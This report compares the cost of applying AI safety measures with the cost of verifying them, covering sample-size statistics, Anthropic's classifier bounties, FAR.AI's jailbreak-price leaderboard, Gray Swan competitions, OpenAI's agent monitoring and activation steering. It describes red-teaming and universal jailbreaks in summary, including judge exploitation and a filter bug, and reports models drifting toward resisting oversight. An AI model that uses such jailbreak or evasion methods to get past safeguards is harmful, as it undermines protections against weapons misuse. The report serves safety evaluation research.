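# The Cost of Verifying AI Safety Measures Compared with the Cost of Applying Them

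## What it costs to apply a safety measure and to check it

A safety measure is any change a developer makes to an AI model, or to the software and people around it, to reduce harm. Some measures filter out dangerous requests before they reach the model. Others are extra training, or small edits to the numbers inside a trained model. Each measure has an application cost, which is the resources needed to put it in place and run it, and a verification cost, which is the resources needed to show that it worked and did no unacceptable damage elsewhere.

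Checking a safety measure on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take far more work than applying it. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in one direction. It needs no training, and a developer can compute the vector in minutes. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove certain knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen, and one run can take less than a day on a single graphics processor (GPU). Checking whether the behaviour really changed, or whether the knowledge is really gone, can take thousands of hours of attacks on the model by skilled people, repeated retraining, or test suites with many thousands of questions.

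### What goes into each cost

Application cost has a one-off part and a running part:

application cost = one-off cost + (overhead per query × number of queries)

A filter that runs a second model over every message adds noticeable overhead. A steering vector adds almost none, because it adds only one sum to a computation that already contains billions of them.

Verification cost has more components. Somebody has to write the test items, the model has to answer them, and a judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, has to grade the answers. For red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a protected model fail, the developer also pays for the searchers' time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives some of these prices. On PaperBench, a test in which an AI agent tries to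 reproduce published machine-learning research, one attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model use. Grading it costs $66 with a cheap model as judge and about $830 with a stronger one, about twice the cost of the attempt. Other tests require training a model. To evaluate one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, a researcher trains it 80 times for 12 hours each.

These costs multiply because an agent's results vary between runs, so careful testers repeat them, and because a developer who changes the model has, strictly speaking, a new model to test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) collects evidence that old results do not carry over. It cites earlier findings that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and that even harmless extra training can weaken earlier safety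 training. Kaplan's own experiments show that changing a model's settings can matter too. A small model was given extra training on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, misbehaviour rose steadily with the share of harmful advice. If a model was tested only with reasoning on, an operator who turns it off to save money is therefore using an untested configuration.

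### Why the costs come apart

A developer applies a measure once, and the work this takes depends on things like the size of the model and the amount of training data. Checking the measure means supporting a claim that, across every input users might send, it fails no more often than a stated rate and does no damage. The work this takes depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out and how many abilities they want to show unharmed, not on how simple the measure was to build. A vector that took five minutes to build and a training programme that took five months need the same number of clean samples to support the same claim.

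Applying a safety measure can cost more than verifying it when a system is used heavily. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Volume has probably grown since, as OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Suppose that an answer costs one cent to produce and that a filter adds one per cent to this. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the filter costs $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year, and three weeks of that spending would cover a $5 million test programme. A small company with 10,000 queries a day would pay only one dollar a day for the same filter, so verification would be nearly its whole cost.

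A developer can also save work by writing a test once and running it on a filter, a steering vector and a retrained model. The Hugging Face article's most extreme example of reuse is NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for thousands of small neural networks. Building it took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips, and it has since saved researchers between one and a hundred or more GPU-hours on each comparison they look up. But testers mostly reuse the questions and the original model's answers. They still have to generate and grade new answers for every newly modified model.

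### How many clean samples a low failure rate takes

The failure rate is the probability that the model misbehaves on an input from a stated distribution, such as a month of real user messages. The simplest way to estimate it is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing independent inputs, running the model on each, and counting the failures. With a good safety measure, the count will often be zero, which leaves open how low the failure rate is.

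Call the true failure rate p. One sample comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so after n samples with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When a drug trial shows no cases of an adverse effect, companies routinely use the rule to set an upper bound on the risk, and regulators require them to, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

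The same rule gives the number of clean samples needed for a target rate, and multiplying that number by the price per sample gives the total price. The table assumes one cent for a chat answer and $1.84 for a rollout, which is one complete run of an AI agent on one task. The rollout price is the average calculated from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000.

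| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples | Chat answers at $0.01 | Agent rollouts at $1.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $55,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $550,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $5.5 million |

Whether a target of one harmful output per million queries is needlessly strict depends on traffic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that at a million queries a day, that rate still produces about one harmful output daily. At 2.5 billion queries a day, it produces 2,500.

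The sums in the table for chat answers are small when failures are common, but detecting rare failures takes many more prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model fails on one prompt in 100, a test of 299 prompts has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined are larger than that. If the model fails on one prompt in 10,000, the same chance requires 29,956 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would find no failures in such a model about 95% of the time. A perfect score on AdvBench shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most one in 174.

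The table is also a minimum, for several reasons.

A model that meets the target can easily fail the test. A model that fails once in 20,000 samples, half the target rate of one in 10,000, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 samples without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be near one in 285,000. A single failure does not rule out showing that the model meets the target, but it means more samples are needed. The bound is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, so the same target takes about 47,000 or 63,000 samples. The tester has to fix the sample size beforehand or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the results, because adding samples until the model passes invalidates the 95% confidence level.

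The result also depends on how reliably the judge detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask of every report of "zero events" how thoroughly the researchers looked for the events, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If the judge catches four failures in five, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. False alarms are a bigger problem at these rates. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 30,000 clean answers produce about 300 flags, and a person has to read them all before calling the result clean, which adds labour to the $300 cost of the test.

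Independence between prompts matters as much. Test writers often make many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, in which n prompts, grouped into families of m that share a template, have an effective sample size of n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same family. With families of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, 30,000 prompts are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation, but any positive correlation reduces the effective sample.

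The most serious problem is that the bound holds only for inputs like those in the sample. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This may be unsurprising, since the tests were meant to contain attacks and most users are not attackers. Kaur concedes that the test sets may be more like real attack traffic, which nobody has published at scale. Still, even with more samples, a clean result on one distribution does not limit the failure rate on another unless the tester can argue for a link between them.

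Red-teaming can require fewer trials than a fixed list of prompts because it searches for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. In an illustration with invented rates, Kaur supposes that a team breaks an unsafe model nine times in ten and an acceptable one only once in ten. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable go up by a factor of nine. To get equally strong evidence from a fixed list of prompts, a tester trying to tell a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need around 4,400 answers without a failure. However, a whole red-teaming campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The team also has to know its own success rate, which means practising on a model that it knows to be unsafe. Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports this rate.

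### How many questions a side effect takes

A side effect is an unintended change in behaviour or ability. For example, a model may get worse at arithmetic or start refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). The rate being measured is seldom near zero, so the tester is looking for a small difference between two large numbers, which requires a different calculation.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly before a safety measure and 79% after it. The tester accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop of this size (the power). The usual formula for two separate samples is

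n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21] / 0.01² ≈ 25,600 questions for each model

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The difference sits squared in the denominator, so halving the drop that one wants to catch quadruples the number of questions.

Giving both models the same questions makes this far cheaper. Most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and these say nothing about which model is better. All the information lies in the questions on which the two differ. If d is the share of such questions and δ the drop in accuracy, the requirement becomes approximately

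n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

With d at 5% and δ at one percentage point, n is about 3,900. In a sample of that size, about 195 answers would change, 117 from right to wrong and 78 from wrong to right. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse to find the smallest difference that a finished study could reliably have detected. Two of its systems disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, which makes that difference 8.3 percentage points, so a comparison like that could miss a large side effect more often than not.

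Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general version of the calculation that allows for repeated answers to each question. In its worked example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many. Miller suggests about a thousand questions as a sensible minimum for a new test. Miller also measured how much related questions widen the error bars. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage as when it treated them as unrelated. The test therefore carried about as much information as a thousand unrelated questions.

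The number of questions a paired test needs depends on d, the share of questions whose score flips, which in turn depends on how much the measure changes the model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports flip rates for compression, which makes models cheaper to run. Compression is not a safety measure, but the same statistics apply when testing whether a change made a model worse. Rerunning an unchanged model, or running it on different hardware, flipped the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions because of tiny rounding errors. Most of the compressed versions flipped between 3% and 13%. Detecting a one-point drop would take about 1,000 questions at a flip rate of 1.3% and about 9,900 at 12.6%. A measure that changes the model less is therefore cheaper to check as well as to apply, at least when checking ordinary accuracy.

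A test can fail to find a significant drop even when there is one. Kaplan recommends reporting, next to every "no change" result, the largest change that the data don't rule out. For safety measures, this number is more useful than the "no change" result itself, because the developer is claiming that any damage is small.

### Many possible side effects at once

Nobody knows in advance where a side effect will turn up, so a thorough tester checks many areas, such as arithmetic, coding, medicine, minority languages, politeness, and willingness to be shut down. If each check has a 5% risk of false alarm, 20 checks on an undamaged model will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 100 checks, a false alarm is almost certain. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such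 comparisons, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correction.

Checking many abilities is expensive mainly because each one needs its own questions. With 20 checks, the correction raises the requirement from 3,900 questions per check to about 7,500, which is less than double, but the total is around 150,000. For 100 abilities the total is over 900,000, and both models must answer every question. That costs about $19,000 at one cent per answer, or more than $3 million for agent abilities at $1.84 per rollout. Even then, each check has 80% power, so if a measure lowered five abilities by one point each, the checks would miss at least one of them about two times in three.

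A single average score works well when damage is spread evenly across tasks, but it hides concentrated damage, which is more likely after a targeted safety measure. In simulations, Kübler and colleagues found that a pooled test was the most sensitive to evenly spread damage, while a test based on the single worst drop did better when only one task had suffered. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested a model on seven kinds of misbehaviour after harmful training. The overall score did not change, but two of the seven, pursuit of the model's own interests and resistance to human oversight, had clearly shifted.

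### Three questions for any cheaper method

These costs give testers good reason to look for shortcuts, and many shortcuts are sound. Testers can see where a shortcut's savings come from by asking what quantity it estimates, what assumption it relies on, and which failures it would miss.

Assumptions can replace much of the road testing needed to verify that a self-driving car is safe. By the rule of three, showing that a car matches the fatality rate of human drivers takes about 275 million miles without a death. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes a method that needs only 69 million miles to verify the same rate, because it counts the confidence assessors already had in the car before road tests began. If that confidence was misplaced, the method can pass an unsafe car that the other 206 million miles of driving would have exposed.

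Kübler and colleagues propose a way to check for side effects with fewer questions. They ran one model ten times, with some randomness, on a set of 12,032 questions, and proposed dropping the nearly half on which the outcome never varied. The remaining questions no longer estimate the model's accuracy, only whether a modified version got worse. They assume that the questions whose outcomes vary under random noise are also the ones that a modification will flip. This mostly held for compression. The shortened set kept 2,116 of the 2,472 questions that flipped in the most heavily compressed version. It could fail badly for unlearning, because a poorly executed unlearning run would destroy knowledge the model had reliably shown, and the shortened set leaves out the questions that the model always answered correctly.

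## Classifiers against weapons misuse, and the red-teaming that tested them

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published figures for the costs of both applying and verifying Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model past its safeguards on most questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that universal jailbreaks are the most dangerous kind, because a person without scientific training needs good answers to many questions in a row and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

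### How the filters work

The training data starts from a list of rules in plain English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It lists permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry and common medications, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions on all these topics, then writes both harmless and harmful answers. Anthropic translates and rephrases this material and inserts it into known jailbreaks, so that the filters are trained on the same content in many forms. It also adds harmless conversations from contractors to help the filters learn what to let through.

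Anthropic then trains two language models on these examples to act as filters. The input filter reads the user's message. The output filter reads the answer as the protected model writes it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the filter stops the answer. To cover a new threat, a developer edits the list and generates new examples, which takes far less work than writing them by hand.

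### The 2025 versions

The 2025 paper covers two main versions of the system, and the best-known figures for cost and for red-teaming belong to different ones.

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (prizes for outsiders who find flaws), to recruit people to red-team an early prototype. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours red-teaming, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. A language model judged each answer by comparing it with what a model without safeguards would give.

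None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unprotected model. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When full detail was required, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports combined. These scores may be too high, since the most successful participants did well mostly by exploiting the judge, for example with very long answers that happened to contain the expected phrases.

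Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour of red-teaming. If skilled testers charged $100 an hour, which is a guess, the same work would have cost about $470,000. A bounty is cheap for the developer partly because most participants are paid nothing.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a version for chemical weapons only, with smaller filters, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. That version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

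In an automated test of this less strict version, fewer than 5% of 5,681 attack prompts succeeded, all of them of kinds absent from the training data. Without the filters, 86% of automated attacks succeeded. The thousands of hours of red-teaming had tested a version that was too strict to sell, so the evidence for the less strict version was much weaker.

The red-teaming did reveal a bug that testing the filters alone would have missed. The surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer, which made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak.

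### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first attacked the old design again. Across 695,000 queries, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions. The red-teamers who found those four reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

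A structural weakness of the old design was that the output filter never saw the question. Anthropic replaced both the input and output filters with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. This was harder to break but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a cheaper first check that screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

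In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. A model produces large arrays of internal numbers as it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of conversations on to the full filter.

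The table sets the versions side by side. The old design as retested in 2026 serves as the baseline for the later overheads.

| Version | Compute overhead | Refusals on real traffic | Testing | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | above 23.7% | about 44% | 4,720 hours | 0 |
| 2025 chemical-weapons version | 23.7% | 0.38 points added | 5,681 automated attacks | 0 |
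| Old design, retested | baseline | 0.073% | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 × baseline | 0.038% | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 0.28 × baseline | 0.036% | 569,000 queries | 0 in the bounty, some by outside experts |
| Final version with probe | 0.035 × baseline | 0.050% | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | 0 |

The final version adds 3.5% as much compute as the old design did. If the old design added close to the 23.7% reported in 2025, the new filters add only about 0.8% to the compute needed for an answer. Refusals also fell, but most of the drop from 0.38% came before the new design, because the old design's refusal rate was already only 0.073% when it was retested.

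Low average refusal rates can hide over-refusal in particular fields. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate filters did. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that when he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and routed it to an older model.

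The cost of applying the classifiers clearly fell between 2025 and 2026, but it is much less clear that the cost of verifying them did. Red-teamers spent fewer hours on the final version than on the 2025 prototype, but the top prize rose from $15,000 to $35,000, and reaching that version took red-teaming campaigns against four systems, with almost 1.7 million queries in total.

The shorter final campaign also produced weaker evidence. It found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design, so the new rate was just over a quarter of the old one. But if the two systems were equally easy to break and queries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new design would occur about 15% of the time. There are good reasons to expect the new design to be stronger, but these counts alone don't establish that it is.

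### Running costs at scale, and OpenAI's 20%

If each answer costs one cent, the 23.7% overhead costs as much in a year as the $95,000 in prize money when a service handles about 110,000 queries a day. With a 0.8% overhead, the service would have to handle about 3 million queries a day to reach the same cost.

Other kinds of monitoring still take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The system watches AI agents, mostly during training and testing, for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. It has the same general layout as Anthropic's filters, with lightweight detectors checking every token and automated investigators, which need more computing power, examining anything suspicious.

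The overheads probably differ because Anthropic's filters look for one subject in a conversation, whereas OpenAI's investigators go through an agent's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events. The percentages also have different bases. OpenAI applies the 20% only to the workloads it monitors and notes that the figure varies a lot between them. The 20% also excludes staff time. When the system raises its most serious alert, employees have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm and are otherwise expected to pause the work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

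### What a clean red-teaming result can support

The rule of three cannot be used to infer a very low failure rate from the 198,000 queries in Anthropic's last red-teaming campaign, because the rule assumes independent samples and an attacker's attempts build on each other.

A single average also can't describe the failure rate, because the rate depends on whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak. Until someone does, nearly every attack fails. After that, the person who found it succeeds on most questions, and so does anyone they share it with.

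Participants come closer to being independent samples than queries do. Suppose that the 183 active people in the 2025 bounty were a random draw from everyone who might attack the system, and that they worked separately. None found a universal jailbreak, so by the rule of three, the share of potential attackers who could find one with similar effort would be at most about 1.6%. That would still allow up to 16 successes among a thousand attackers, and if one of them published the jailbreak, others could use it. These assumptions also favour the system, because Anthropic selected participants partly for ethical judgment, and a state weapons programme would not limit itself to the effort that a $15,000 prize attracts.

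The campaign does show that people with these skills, this access and these incentives did not find a universal jailbreak in roughly this many hours. That is useful to know because many would-be attackers have less skill and patience, but it is weak evidence about better-equipped attackers. For example, the bounty for the two-stage version in the table ended without a universal jailbreak after 569,000 queries, almost three times as many as the final version faced. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

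### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Running a fixed set of attacks against each new version costs much less than running another bounty, but nobody designed the old attacks to beat the new version. Sharma and colleagues reran a tenth of the prompts from their bounty against several systems. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had already softened their questions to get past the filters. With both filters in place, the rate was 0.5%. An improved set of filters did better still, but the researchers warn that this result may not be representative because the participants had never attacked those filters.

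The old design's record supports the same conclusion. In the 2025 automated test, no single type of attack produced answers to all ten questions. In the retest, people who could respond to refusals found four universal jailbreaks. The two tests used different thresholds and questions, which may explain some of the gap. Still, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from their own experience that developers who rely only on synthetic tests risk overfitting to a limited set of cases, and that they must also continue regular human red-teaming.

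How testers choose their attacks matters even when nobody adapts to refusals. In July 2026, FAR.AI compared two ways of choosing attacks for its public ranking of model safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a kit of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields.

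Sixty-three of the 1,000 random attacks (6%) were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the expert's 500 (77%). Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. A tester with only the random set would have badly underestimated what a knowledgeable attacker could do. The random set still worked well for finding weak spots, since its success rates across the two models and five fields ranked in almost the same order as the expert's, with a correlation of 0.93.

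### Price to break as a unit

FAR.AI's main result is the average cost of the model use needed to find one universal jailbreak by random search. This was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost for these two models at more than $14,200.

This kind of test is cheap. The random search used an estimated $3,700 of model time on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, based on the average cost per jailbreak and the number found. Timm and colleagues reduced the cost by testing in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per field, and only those that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken about 2.2 million attempts, while the first stage took 240,000.

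A price has advantages over a failure rate. It measures the effort an attack takes, which is what red-teaming is meant to establish, and a government can compare it with the budgets of the attackers it worries about. The ranking of the models also stayed the same under every cost-model setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on definitions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch article, gives a price of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, averaged over many jailbreaks, some of them near copies of each other. For the same model and field, the technical report also estimates that an attacker would spend $206 to find just one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick first screening.

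The $14,200 floor requires even more caution. It comes from the rule of three, which is valid here because the random attacks are independent draws from a fixed pool. But the floor rises with the number of attacks tried. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many and still found nothing, the floor would have been about $142,000, with no change in the safeguards. Finding no successes in 1,000 draws is also compatible with up to 0.3% of the pool working, which would be up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million.

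The floor also covers only attackers who pick at random from this kit. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at this scale, although they can be the most effective against strong safeguards. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert needs weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Two weeks of that expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, which is below the floor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states most of these limits. It describes the ranking as a minimum bar and the prices as a measure of how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools.

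A manual check of 600 answers found that the automated judge had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks, and 33% in biology. If its misses were spread evenly, a biological attack that worked every time would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. Such misses could partly explain why no biological attack met the bar against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ten universal jailbreaks in biology met the bar against the older Grok 4.3 under the same judge, and because, according to The Cognitive Revolution, developers focused their early safeguard work on biology.

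The two Grok versions also show how quickly a test result goes out of date. Grok 4.5 no longer had the weaknesses in biology that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many in each of the other four fields. A buyer who relied on the old result would have expected too many weaknesses in biology and too few in some of the other fields.

Another option is to measure the attacker's time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attempts to break many different systems, Davies reported that every system eventually failed, but that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Hours account for the skilled labour that FAR.AI's prices leave out. They are harder to compare, though, because attackers vary widely in skill and tools can speed up their work. For strong safeguards, where most of the cost is labour, a useful report would probably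 give the hours, the testers' skill and the money spent on model use.

### Sharing the cost of attackers

Developers can save money by letting one crowd of red-teamers attack many models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has run 19 public competitions since September 2024. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that they produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and paid out more than $1 million in prizes, or roughly $7,000 per model, compared with $95,000 for Anthropic's one prototype.

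In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, or about 220,000 per model, slightly more than Anthropic's final version received. On average 2.8% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, to 11.4% for the easiest. Even at 0.3% per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying could eventually succeed. The competition's rates are not comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted methods that worked on most of a set of questions.

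Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke anything. Since the models in the competition were breakable, one red-teamer's failure to break a model is weak evidence that it is secure. The result also suggests that the number of participants in a campaign matters less than how many of them have broken similar systems before.

Gray Swan reuses attacks from the competitions in its own tests, and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One set of attackers therefore helps test dozens of later models. In November 2026, 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, as did 2.9% of those for biological weapons. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. Reused attacks have the same weakness as other fixed test sets, though new competitions add new attacks. Pooling also divides participants' attention among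 models, and they aren't told which model they are attacking, so nobody spends weeks studying one company's filters, as a serious attacker might.

Outsiders also do some of this work without being asked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers keep finding jailbreaks in leading models, and companies can usually fix them once they know, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. A reporting channel would cost a developer little compared with a bounty, and it would bring in reports of attacks on the deployed system. The developer would still have to test each fix, because a filter updated to block a new attack may also start refusing harmless questions.

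## Activation steering and the validation of its effects

A filter can only block an answer or let it through, so its main side effect is over-refusal. Activation steering changes how the model computes every answer. A vector meant to make a model more honest could also change its politeness, its political leanings or its readiness to refuse dangerous requests, and most of the cost of steering lies in finding out whether it does. (Testers also steer models to provoke rare failures, but here the vector is the safety measure.)

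### How to make a steering vector

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these activations, and shifting the activations in that direction makes the behaviour more common.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out a recipe that many later studies follow. To make a model more impatient, for example, a developer would take these steps:

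1. Write pairs of contrasting examples. Both copies in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, such as whether to have a small cake now or a larger one later. One copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Subtract the patient activations from the impatient ones, and average the differences over all pairs.
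4. Multiply the average by a strength, which can be negative to make the model more patient instead.
5. Add the result to the activations at that layer for every token after the user's prompt.

With N pairs, and with aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ as the activations for the two copies of question i, the vector v and its use at strength m are

v = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

new activations = old activations + m × v

The two copies differ only in their last letter, so most of what they share cancels out. An earlier method used a single pair, which gave noisier vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still chooses the average over many pairs because it is simpler and well supported.

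Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour. Each pair takes two forward passes (runs of text through the model), so computing a vector took 580 to 2,000 passes, or about five minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning the same model on the same kind of data took ten minutes on two GPUs. Steering therefore saved about 15 GPU-minutes, which is trivial compared with the effort of checking either method.

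The standard method adds one vector per token while the model is running. More elaborate methods can require more computation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes one that takes 13 milliseconds to fit once the activations are available, but adds 32% to generation time. A reduced version adds 7%, but scores 1.8 percentage points lower on a test of truthful and informative answers.

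### The validation grid

The developer still has to choose a layer and a strength. A bad layer can reverse the effect: *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the standard vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers. Too much strength damages the text. The number of answers needed to try every combination is

answers = layers × strengths × target behaviours × test sets × questions per set

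Testing one target behaviour at five layers and six strengths on ten test sets of 500 questions produces 150,000 answers. If every question is multiple-choice and takes one forward pass, checking the vector takes between 75 and 260 times as many passes as making it. Steering seven behaviours, as Panickssery and colleagues did, would bring the total to just over a million answers. Written answers require more work because the model needs a further pass for each token and a judge has to grade the result.

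Even 150,000 answers measure the effects of steering only roughly. If steering changes the score on 5% of questions, a paired test with 500 questions can reliably detect a drop of about 2.8 percentage points, but not a drop of one point.

The ratio of GPU time spent evaluating steering vectors to GPU time spent making them varies greatly between papers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports three to four GPU-hours per model for extracting 1,536 vectors and 10 to 18 for evaluating about 98,000 steering configurations, so evaluation took only around four times as much GPU time as extraction. The gap is much wider in *IDEEA* (2026), which describes a method that picks a different vector for each input. Making the vectors requires a GPU only for one forward pass over the examples, but reproducing the reported sweeps takes about 1,200 GPU-hours, mostly to generate answers for evaluation.

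### Comparing steering with a prompt

Before looking for side effects, a developer should know whether steering works better than asking the model to behave differently. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests this by having a model follow an instruction while including a given concept, such as baseball, in its answer. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

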